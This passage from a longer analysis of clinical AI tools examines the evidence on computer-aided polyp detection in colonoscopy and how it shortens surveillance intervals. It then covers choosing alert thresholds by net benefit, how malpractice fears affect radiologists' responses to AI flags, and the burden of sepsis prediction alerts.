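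The last rows about adenomas are more informative because they show advanced adenomas separately. Nearly one in five adenomas found without the software was advanced, compared with about one in twenty of the extra adenomas found with it. The confidence interval for the change in advanced adenomas includes no increase.

With the software, doctors found harmless polyps in 3 to 5 more patients per 100, depending on how the trials are combined. Doctors usually remove these too, because they cannot be sure by eye that a polyp is harmless. Removal adds laboratory work and a small risk of bleeding. The software may not have this effect everywhere. In the Taiwanese trial of 1,356 patients, doctors removed harmless polyps from 4.6% of patients with CADe and 4.1% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

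The benefit may be smaller in ordinary practice, because doctors in a trial know that researchers are watching them. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026), a trial with 914 patients and ten experienced doctors, found no clear difference: doctors detected adenomas in 34.5% of patients with the software and 32.9% without it. A much larger study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), compared randomly selected American veterans' hospitals that received the devices with others that did not. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, detection rose by 4 points at the equipped hospitals and fell slightly at the others, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. This rise in routine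 care is about half the increase in the pooled trials.

### From a small adenoma to another colonoscopy

After removing adenomas, doctors decide when the patient should return for a repeat examination, known as surveillance. The interval depends partly on how many adenomas they found, so a more sensitive examination can shorten it even if every extra adenoma is tiny. American and European guidelines treat small, low-risk adenomas very differently.

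| Adenomas found, all under 10 mm | Next colonoscopy, American rules | Next colonoscopy, European rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | No surveillance |
| 1 or 2 | 7 to 10 years | No surveillance |
| 3 or 4 | 3 to 5 years | No surveillance |
| 5 to 10 | 3 years | 3 years |
| More than 10 | 1 year | 3 years |

Suppose a doctor in Chicago removes two 4-millimetre adenomas from a 62-year-old man and plans to have him return in seven to ten years. The software then marks a third adenoma, 3 millimetres across, which shortens the interval to three to five years. The software may find more tiny adenomas at that next examination too. In Brussels, the third adenoma would not change his follow-up schedule.

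Lui, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Polyps on Subsequent Colonoscopy Surveillance*, simulated this effect using the records of 3,735 patients in Hong Kong. They added the extra polyps CADe would be expected to find and recalculated each patient's surveillance interval. The interval shortened for 19.1% of patients under the American rules and 1.9% under the European ones.

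Both percentages are probably too high. Lui and colleagues took a gain of 0.18 adenomas per colonoscopy from earlier trials, but the average in their simulated patients rose from 0.81 to 1.69, a gain of 0.88, which is almost five times as large. The contrast between the two sets of rules is more believable, because Hsu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real patients. Under the American rules, 10.4% of the CADe group and 7.2% of the comparison group would have to return in three to five years. Under the European rules, nearly equal shares of the two groups, 18.4% and 17.9%, would have to return in three years.

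### How the model projects cancers and deaths

A trial that counted cancers would need very many patients and at least ten years. Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, used a microsimulation instead. This kind of model simulates individual people and moves each between states, such as healthy, adenoma, cancer or dead, with probabilities taken from real studies. Running it with and without CADe gives two sets of outcomes to compare.

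The model simulated four groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 over ten years. In two of the groups, everyone had a screening colonoscopy, with or without CADe. In the other two, people had a colonoscopy only after a stool test had found hidden blood, as in many European programmes. In the model, everyone attended all their screening and surveillance appointments.

| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without CADe | With CADe | Difference |
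|---|---|---|---|
| **Colonoscopy as the screening test** | | | |
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | −11 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | −2 |
| People needing surveillance | 2,645 | 3,280 | +635 |
| **Colonoscopy after a positive stool test** | | | |
| Bowel cancers | 582 | 577 | −5 |
| People needing surveillance | 5,226 | 5,308 | +82 |

The American guideline uses the first three differences. The 635 is a number of people, though some summaries make it sound like a number of procedures. The number of additional colonoscopies could be higher, because one person may have several in ten years and because patients who already needed surveillance may have to come back sooner.

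By these estimates, doctors would need to use CADe on about 909 people to prevent one cancer, and about 58 of those people would enter surveillance because of it. The confidence intervals include possible harm, ranging from 35 fewer to 17 more cancers per 10,000 people and from 10 fewer to 18 more deaths. The increase in surveillance is much more certain, at 582 to 688 people per 10,000. The model showed no meaningful change in bleeding or perforation (a hole in the bowel wall).

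### The assumption that matters most

Patients of doctors with high adenoma detection rates have been observed to get fewer bowel cancers in the years after a colonoscopy. The model uses this pattern to estimate how many cancers the extra adenoma detections prevent. It assumes that a doctor whose rate rises because of software protects patients as much as a doctor whose rate was higher to begin with.

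Clinical experts who advised NICE doubted this. The pattern dates from before AI, when a doctor with a high detection rate probably had better technique and exposed more of the bowel lining to the camera. Such a doctor would also find more large adenomas and more sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that can turn into cancer too. Software can only mark what the camera shows, and most of the extra growths it detects are tiny.

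The size of the effect is also uncertain. Hsu and colleagues cite the usual rule that each additional percentage point in the detection rate lowers the risk of a later cancer by 3%. By that rule, an 8-point increase would prevent about 7 of the 34 cancers per 10,000 that appear after a screening colonoscopy, whereas the model estimates 11. That estimate may still be right, because the model used newer data on the link between detection and later cancer, but Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to such assumptions.

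The model may understate the benefit because it covers too few years. If an adenoma takes ten years or more to become cancer, many of the cancers that removal prevents would have appeared after the period the model covers. A longer model would also include more of the extra surveillance, so it would not necessarily favour CADe, but it would be a fairer test of removing small adenomas.

GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of American health records in which interval cancers after AI-assisted colonoscopy occurred at nearly half the earlier rate. However, HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* reports that the analysis compared colonoscopies from 2015–2019 with those from 2022–2025, so any other improvement between the two periods would count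 in favour of AI. By the 3% rule, halving the cancer rate would take a rise in detection of about 23 percentage points, nearly three times what the trials found, so most of the fall probably has other causes.

### Three panels, one body of evidence

In March 2025, three expert panels published advice on CADe within about two weeks of each other. They used the same review of 44 trials and the same model but reached three different conclusions.

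| Panel | Advice | Patients covered | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGA | No recommendation for or against | Adults having a colonoscopy | Benefits and burdens are close, and the evidence is very uncertain |
| The BMJ | Weak recommendation against routine use | Adults having a colonoscopy for any reason | Many patients would bear the burdens, while the benefits are small and uncertain |
| European society | Weak recommendation in favour | Adults having screening or surveillance | A possible reduction in cancer matters more than the burdens |

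By the model's estimates, an individual has about a 1 in 900 chance of avoiding bowel cancer over ten years and about a 1 in 16 chance of entering surveillance because of the software. People who understand these odds may still choose differently, depending on how much they fear cancer and how much they mind colonoscopy, with its laxatives and day off work.

The European panel chose between two prepared statements by 13 votes to 6. Both described the benefits as uncertain, but the one in favour gave more weight to possibly avoiding cancer and death, and the one against gave more to avoiding extra colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis. The winning statement also refers to patients "who have already decided to undergo colonoscopy". This is a reasonable argument, since these patients have shown that they will put up with some trouble to lower their risk, but they may not want another colonoscopy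 in three years.

*Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), the BMJ panel's guideline, gave more weight to the burdens because they are likely to affect many patients. The panel's 21 members included three patient partners. The panel found that patients value a lower risk of death but worry about overdiagnosis and more frequent surveillance. However, according to Bretthauer and colleagues, it found no relevant studies of what patients want from CADe itself, so both panels had to guess. A survey that showed patients the two chances above would cost much less than another detection trial.

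The AGA panel called the increase in adenoma detection important, because hospitals use the detection rate to judge colonoscopy quality, but gave priority to cancers and deaths. Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance* (2025) reports that the panel's draft had favoured CADe and that the panel withdrew this advice after public comments. The panel also considered cost and resources, which the BMJ panel left for a later update.

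The three positions are closer than they look, because under the grading system that the panels used, a weak recommendation means that doctors and patients can reasonably choose either way. A hospital can therefore buy CADe or decline it without going against either the BMJ panel or the European society.

British advice is also divided. SHTG's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted lower gastrointestinal (GI) endoscopy* (2025) reports that Health Technology Wales supported routine adoption and estimated a cost of £4,197 for each additional year of life in full health. In March 2026, NICE allowed English hospitals to use six products for four years while the companies collect evidence on later cancers, the size of the adenomas found and changes in patients' care. It estimated that each product has only about a 50% chance of being good value, and noted that its economic model did not fully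 count the extra surveillance. NICE's approach seems the most useful of these because it makes access depend on collecting the missing data.

### Leave harmless polyps in place

Some systems also classify polyps, which is called computer-aided diagnosis (CADx). If the software could reliably recognise a harmless polyp, the doctor could leave it alone. European guidance already allows doctors to leave polyps under 5 millimetres in the lowest part of the bowel if they are highly confident that the polyps are not adenomas. In a different strategy, "resect and discard", the doctor removes a small polyp but doesn't send it to the laboratory, which saves money but doesn't spare the patient the removal.

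*Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy* gives the usual standard for leaving polyps in place, which requires at least 90% of "not an adenoma" judgments to be correct. Whether a system meets this standard depends on the local mix of polyps. Suppose it classifies 80% of adenomas and 80% of other polyps correctly. Among 100 tiny polyps of which 30 are adenomas, it would judge 62 not to be adenomas and be right about 56 of them, or 90%. If 50 were adenomas, it would judge 50 not to be adenomas and be right about only 40, or 80%.

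The evidence for CADx is still thin. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, found nine studies in which doctors used it during live examinations, each covering 61 to 630 polyps. In some studies CADx helped doctors recognise adenomas, while in others it made no clear difference or made doctors worse at it. Several studies left out the polyps hardest to judge. Some also counted sessile serrated lesions as harmless, which would be a dangerous mistake in practice. NICE allows CADx only in research.

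Even a perfect classifier would not stop tiny adenomas from shortening the surveillance interval, because it would correctly label them as adenomas. It would prevent the removal of harmless polyps, but these do not usually shorten the interval.

### Use CADe only for higher-risk patients

Another option is to use the software only in colonoscopies that follow a positive stool test. In the model, this adds about 16 people to surveillance for each cancer prevented, compared with 58 when colonoscopy is the screening test. More than half of patients with a positive stool test need surveillance anyway, so finding another small adenoma is less likely to change their follow-up.

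*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two large trials in people with positive stool tests. In both, CADe found more small adenomas but did not increase detection of advanced lesions, perhaps because doctors examine these patients carefully and already find most of the large ones. If so, CADe may not prevent the five cancers per 10,000 that the model predicted.

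A hospital could instead give the software to less experienced doctors. In the Taiwanese trial, their detection rate rose from 47.9% to 58.0%, while senior doctors' rate rose less. But NICE found mixed evidence on whether less experienced doctors benefit more. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that detection rose in the veterans' hospitals regardless of the doctors' skill.

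### Lengthen the surveillance interval

Changing the surveillance rules is the most promising remedy, because it deals directly with tiny adenomas. The existing rules are based on studies of patients whose doctors searched without AI. Those studies would have counted the man in Chicago as having two adenomas, because nobody would have seen the third. The American rules treat him as a higher-risk patient, even though his risk is closer to that of patients with two adenomas and removing the third can only have lowered it.

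Lui and colleagues suggest reconsidering the intervals after colonoscopy with CADe for a similar reason. American guidelines already extended the interval for one or two small adenomas in 2020, from 5–10 years to 7–10, according to *Evaluation of Polyp Detection Rates Following Changes in Colonoscopy Surveillance Intervals* (2026). The next step could be to stop counting adenomas of 5 millimetres or less that only the software noticed. No trial has tested that rule, and doctors would need to record whether the doctor or the software detected each polyp first. Hospitals that already follow the European rules avoid most of the problem without such a rule.

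## Set the threshold at which the system flags a patient

Few hospitals can rewrite the surveillance rules that follow a colonoscopy, but many can adjust the threshold at which their own software flags a patient. In the forecast for 10,000 patients, moving from setting A to setting B would find 15 more cases and produce 990 more false flags. Whether that change is worthwhile depends on values as well as accuracy.

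### Net benefit

In 2006 Vickers and Elkin published decision curve analysis, a method of evaluating tests that accounts for the relative harm of missed cases and false flags. It starts from p, the lowest risk of disease at which acting on a flag is worthwhile. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, so p is 10%. Nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

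Net benefit uses the same ratio to subtract false positives (FP) from true positives (TP) among n patients:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a value of 0.0054 is equivalent to finding 54 cases among 10,000 patients with no false positives.

| Lowest risk worth acting on (p) | False flags as bad as one missed case | Setting A | Setting B |
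|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.0075 | 0.0080 |
| 1.5% | about 66 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.0070 | 0.0065 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0054 | 0.0017 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0025 | −0.0070 |

Setting B flags 1,005 patients whom setting A does not, and 15 of them, or 1.5%, have the disease. B is therefore the better setting only if a 1.5% risk is worth acting on. B is better when the minimum risk worth acting on is 1%, A is better when it is 5%, and the two are about equal at 1.5%.

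Setting B's net benefit falls below zero once p exceeds 6.0%, which is B's positive predictive value. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so at a p of 10% the hospital would do better with no system than with setting B. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) calls a model "clinically harmful" if, at some value of p, it does worse than treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is better.

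A decision curve plots net benefit against p. Vickers and colleagues warn that researchers often misuse it by finding the range of p where their model looks best and then recommending that range to doctors. The hospital should choose a reasonable range first and then check which setting has the highest net benefit within it.

### Where p comes from

The right p depends on what happens after a flag. It can be very low if the next step is a blood test, but should be higher if it is surgery. It also depends on how well treatment works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. At a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so p is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, p would be 5%.

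Breast radiologists using BI-RADS, their standard reporting scale, generally recommend an early repeat scan for a finding with at most a 2% chance of being cancer, and a biopsy for anything above that. They therefore accept up to 49 unnecessary biopsies to avoid delaying one cancer diagnosis. By that standard, setting A is slightly better than setting B.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* describes p as subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. Committee members can disagree about p and still choose the same setting. If one would act at 2% and another only at 10%, both should choose setting A.

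Many developers avoid the question by choosing the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This still weighs missed cases against false flags, because maximising the index gives the same answer as maximising net benefit with p equal to the prevalence. Setting A scores 0.75 and setting B scores 0.80, so a developer using the index would choose B. At a prevalence of 1%, that choice treats one missed case as equal in harm to 99 false flags, which the developer may not have intended.

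### The formula counts an overdiagnosis as a success

Suppose, as before, that 5 of the 15 extra cases would never have harmed the patient. Net benefit, like predictive value, still counts them as useful diagnoses for setting B. If they are counted as false flags instead, B gains only 10 useful diagnoses for its 990 extra false flags, and the value of p at which the two settings tie falls from 1.5% to 1.0%. A hospital whose p lies between those values would wrongly choose B if it used the uncorrected net benefit.

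This correction still overstates setting B's net benefit because it treats overdiagnosis as harmless. If each overdiagnosis does half as much harm as a useful diagnosis does good, the break-even point falls to about 0.75%.

The formula's p can account for overdiagnosis, but only if both settings find the same mix of cases. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) gives the full version, in which (1 − p)/p equals the benefit of treating someone with the disease divided by the harm of treating someone without it. If some cases are harmless, the average benefit falls and p rises. But the harmless cases are concentrated among the extra ones that B finds, so the average understates their effect. If the 80 cases that A finds are all dangerous, only 5 of B's 95 are harmless, and averaging over all 95 moves the tie from 1.5% to just 1.4%.

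*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on 510 prostate biopsy slides that were difficult enough for pathologists to order an extra stain. Lowering the model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 caught 22 more slides labelled as cancer and wrongly flagged 52 more benign ones. Two pathologists re-examined the 22 slides and found at most a minimal low-grade cancer in 18, high-grade cancer in three, and a probable ductal carcinoma, a rarer type, in one.

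The lower threshold produces about two false flags for each extra cancer it finds, or 13 if only the four more serious cancers are counted. It may still be the right choice here, because a false flag leads only to another stain on tissue that the laboratory already has.

The remedy is to count only the cases worth finding as true positives. In their prostate example, Vickers and colleagues count only high-grade cancer as disease and treat a biopsy that finds low-grade cancer as unnecessary. This requires a way to distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, which pathologists have for prostate cancer but not for most small thyroid or breast tumours. For those tumours, a hospital can recalculate the break-even point with several guesses at the share that is harmless and see whether its choice changes.

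### Why thresholds drift towards sensitivity

Developers and doctors both have reason to prefer a threshold that misses fewer cancers. A patient whose cancer is missed can be identified and may sue, whereas an overdiagnosed patient usually feels grateful.

Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) reset the thresholds of three mammography models used in Moscow to diagnose as many women with breast abnormalities as possible. Their paper, *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, used data from 663,606 patients. The highest sensitivity rose from 72% to 99%, but the lowest specificity fell from 75% to 48%. At 48% specificity, the software flags more than half of the women whom radiologists had judged normal.

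Despite the paper's title, its method does not use standard net benefit. One of the method's two equations subtracts true negatives, so correctly clearing a healthy woman lowers the score. The abstract also reports a threefold reduction in false positives, which is incompatible with the fall in specificity. If a vendor says it "optimised net benefit", the buyer should ask for the formula and the value of p.

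Doctors have good reason to think about lawsuits. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases in which 71.3% of claims against radiologists involved diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than half of the breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

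AI could add to this fear by leaving a record that it found something the doctor dismissed. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how jurors might respond. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists being sued for missing an abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether AI was involved, what it had found and whether participants learned its error rates.

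The second experiment had 282 participants and used a similar case, in which a patient suffered brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gives the counts.

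| Radiologist misses a brain bleed | Mock jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed it | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found it | nearly 75% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| AI found it, radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| AI found it, radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

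Radiologists looked considerably worse when they disagreed with a correct AI result than when they had no AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists will therefore avoid disagreeing with AI, and that this will cause patients extra scans, tests and anxiety.

Bernstein proposes telling jurors about the AI's errors, since people otherwise tend to assume it is always right. The fall from 50% to 33% supports him, but it comes from the case in which the AI also missed the bleed. When a doctor has dismissed a flag, the relevant figure is the share of flags that are wrong. At setting B that share is 94%, and a jury that knew this might well find the dismissal reasonable. A hospital that records its own false flags would have the figure ready.

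Reading every scan twice also seems to protect radiologists, though it takes time. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would help when the AI misses the abnormality. Reading a short description is very different from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses.

The penalty for rejecting AI advice extends beyond American jurors and beyond scans. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults. They also included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the AI had recommended standard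 care, the physicians rated accepting its advice 6.0 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 5.3. When it had recommended unusual care, they rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. If further tests are the standard response to a suspicious scan, dismissing a flag looks like rejecting a recommendation for standard care.

Some evidence suggests that doctors get over the fear. British radiologists interviewed for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* were wary at first of overriding a chest X-ray tool but soon became comfortable doing so. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But a doctor who distrusts a flag may still order a scan to be safe, and none of these studies counted the extra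 scans. The juror experiments establish that the incentive exists, but its effect on patients is still unknown.

### Use more than one threshold

A hospital that uses a single threshold treats every patient as if they had the same prior risk. Suppose it also has a specialist clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, compared with 1% on the ordinary wards. Among 10,000 clinic patients, setting B would find 30 more cases than setting A and raise 980 more false flags, so the value of p at which the two settings tie would rise to 3.0%. A committee with a p of 2% should use setting A on the ordinary wards and setting B in the clinic.

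Breast ultrasound shows how much prior risk matters. Wang and colleagues cite American data on women who had an ultrasound in addition to a mammogram. Ultrasound found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 examinations in women with dense breasts and other risk factors, compared with 1.3 per 1,000 in lower-risk women. Of the resulting biopsies, 15% showed cancer in the higher-risk group and 4.9% in the lower-risk group.

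The value of p can also differ between patients. An 85-year-old with heart failure has less to gain from finding a slow-growing tumour than a 50-year-old does, and is more likely to die of something else first. A higher threshold for such patients would reduce overdiagnosis. Some people will see this as rationing by age, so a hospital that uses a higher threshold should say so openly and base it on life expectancy, not age alone.

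### Require a second test to agree

A hospital can also keep the sensitive setting and check its flags before acting on them. Suppose everyone flagged at setting B has a second test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the second test's errors are independent of the first's. About 86 cases and 149 false flags remain after the second test. Setting A alone finds 80 cases and raises more than three times as many false flags. The combination has a higher net benefit than either setting alone at both 1% and 5%. This comparison excludes the cost of the 1,580 second tests.

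The second test therefore has to be cheap and safe, and its errors have to differ from those of the first. Another model trained on similar images may wrongly flag the same shadows. Most overdiagnosed cases would still test positive on both.

Comparing a flagged image with the patient's earlier images is a good second test. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) applied two models to about 130,000 Norwegian mammograms. Among the 5% with the highest scores, nearly 90% showed no cancer. Two radiologists then reviewed 120 high-scoring examinations of women who remained free of cancer for years. They rated 56 of 60 as clearly negative when they had the woman's earlier mammograms for comparison, but only 35 of 60 when they did not.

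The radiologists knew that none of these women had cancer, so both figures are probably too high. The difference between the figures is more trustworthy, because the radiologists knew this about both groups.

In about 70% of the examinations, the models had marked only calcifications, the same specks that caused errors in the older detection software. Ignoring all calcifications would be dangerous, since they were the only sign in a quarter of the cancers the radiologists reviewed. But their shape and spread differed between the two groups, so developers could train models on those differences.

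If AI checks the scans first and radiologists read only those it rates high-risk, the system saves work but does not raise sensitivity, because radiologists never see the cancers that the AI misses. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which this approach would cut radiologists' reading by about 70% but miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

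Requiring agreement is riskier in an emergency. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that AI wrongly flagged 12.65% of brain scans that had no bleed, compared with 0.17% for radiologists. The AI missed 45 bleeds, and the radiologists missed 12 different ones. If doctors acted only when both found a bleed, they would miss all 57, or about 5% of the bleeds. If a specialist instead reviewed every disagreement, the hospital could catch nearly all the bleeds but would have to recheck many scans without one.

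### Use AI to downgrade harmless findings

AI can also reduce testing when doctors already test too many people. The biopsy slides in the study by Blilie and colleagues had all received the extra stain. Even at the very sensitive threshold of 0.01, the model would have avoided 21% to 44% of those stains, depending on the laboratory, without missing any of the 250 slides with cancer. The same threshold would add tests if doctors otherwise tested nobody.

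Breast lesions in BI-RADS category 4A are a natural target for avoiding biopsies. They have a 2% to 10% chance of being cancer, so radiologists recommend a biopsy, but most prove benign. Wang and colleagues describe a model that reclassified 59.6% of 458 such lesions as low-risk. Of the reclassified lesions, 1.5%, or about four, were cancers. That rate is below the 2% at which radiologists normally recommend a biopsy, so an early repeat scan would be consistent with existing practice.

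Another model, trained on 288,767 breast ultrasound examinations, helped radiologists cut false positives by 37.3% and biopsy recommendations by 27.8% in tests, with no loss of sensitivity. These reductions are estimates from past cases. They could be smaller in practice, where a doctor who skips a biopsy on the software's advice takes on a legal risk.

The best evidence from routine care comes from Denmark. After the screening programme there began using AI, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women screened, and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000. That is 76 fewer false positives and 12 more cancers detected per 10,000 women. By the standard formula, this is an improvement at any value of p, though some of the 12 may be overdiagnoses.

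The Danish researchers compared women screened before and after the change, so other differences between the two periods may have contributed to the results. False positives did not fall in the randomised MASAI trial, perhaps because Sweden's low recall rate left little room for improvement. In South Korea, Wang and colleagues found that single readers using AI detected 13.8% more cancers without recalling more women, which is some evidence that AI can help where only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

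### Recalibrate the threshold to local patients

The same threshold can give very different specificity at different sites. Blilie and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 at all three of their sites. The system caught every cancer at each, but its specificity was 81% at the Norwegian hospital whose laboratory and scanner had supplied the training data, 71% at a French laboratory and 52% at a Swiss one.

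Part of the difference between hospitals can come from prevalence, which is easy to correct for. The corrected odds are the model's odds multiplied by the local odds of disease and divided by the odds in the training data. If half of the training scans showed the disease, a score of 50% corresponds to a risk of about 1% in a hospital where 1% of patients have it. This correction works only if the disease and the images look the same in both places. If the scanner or the mix of patients differs, the hospital needs to compare scores with actual diagnoses.

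AUC does not show whether predicted risks are too high or too low. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves AUC unchanged, yet a man with a 40% risk of dangerous cancer would be told his risk was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy. They also cite a real prostate model that underestimated risk so much that doctors would have done better to biopsy every man with a raised PSA level.

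A silent trial supplies the data for the comparison. Staff can group patients by score, check what share of each group had the disease, and recalculate the net benefit of each available setting. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* recommends adjusting net benefit to the average risk of the patients the hospital will use the model on.

A hospital can't tune the threshold finely if it has tested the system on only a few cases of the disease. At the French laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.4 would have avoided 63 stains instead of 47, still without missing a cancer. But only 46 slides had cancer, and a threshold that misses 6% of cancers would miss none in a sample of 46 about one time in 17. The laboratory would need to test several times as many slides with cancer before it could safely raise the threshold that far.

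## Decide what the clinician sees, and when

After a hospital has set the threshold, its clinicians still have to deal with the flags, most of which may be wrong. The hospital can choose who receives a flag, what it recommends, and whether it interrupts a doctor or waits in a list. These choices affect how much work the false flags cause and whether the correct ones help anyone.

### The argument about burden

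Critics of highly sensitive systems argue that even a correct flag is worthless unless it changes a decision for the better. The argument has four premises:

1. A flag can help a patient only if a clinician does something different because of it.
2. The new action must lead to a better result than the clinician's original plan would have.
3. Every flag takes up attention, whether or not it is correct.
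4. That attention comes at the expense of other patients, and clinicians who see many useless flags respond less to the useful ones.

If these claims are true, a vendor has to show that its system improves care without adding to clinicians' work, and high sensitivity isn't evidence of either.

F. Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist at Yale, has run several randomised trials of decision-support alerts. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) write that alerts can help patients only when they substantially change what clinicians do. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) warn in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* that alerts cost little to run but may do a great deal of harm through demands on clinicians' attention, burnout and overtreatment.

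Busy doctors see every extra step in ordering a scan as a waste of time, according to *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging* (Kroencke, Dijk and colleagues, 2025). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found 24 false alerts for every true one and called that load probably unsustainable.

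Missed diagnoses also cause work and harm. A patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed overnight may spend a week in intensive care, which takes far more staff time than checking a few dozen alerts. AI can also save time elsewhere. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* (Jing, Garg and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it to summarise patients' histories, draft reports and prevent unnecessary scans.

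The reply works well for MASAI, where the software replaced most second readings, but less well when one person saves the time and another gets the alerts. Software that drafts a radiologist's reports doesn't save time for a ward nurse who has to answer sepsis warnings. Jing and colleagues also acknowledge that some studies link AI use to more burnout, particularly among radiologists who have heavy workloads or dislike the technology.

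### Sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. It flagged 18% of the patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

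That ratio overstates the model's usefulness. The model correctly flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would therefore have assessed about 38 patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Epic had reported better results. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by the University of Michigan, one of the university's researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered an imprecise way to identify sepsis. A later test in two county emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, reached a harsher conclusion, that random alerts would have had a similar specificity.

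In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The paper notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 for the original in the 2021 study. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, staff would have to assess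 4 to 8 patients for each case, compared with 7 to 14 for the original, which ran silently on the same patients.

Those figures include each patient only once, but clinicians may see several alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues also counted individual alerts and found that staff had to deal with 21 to 35 of them for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran the second version silently at three hospitals near Boston, without retraining it. The model raised six false alarms for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted its predictions hour by hour. Their results imply that the model would have flagged about 58 patients a day across the three hospitals, of whom eight or nine went on to develop sepsis.

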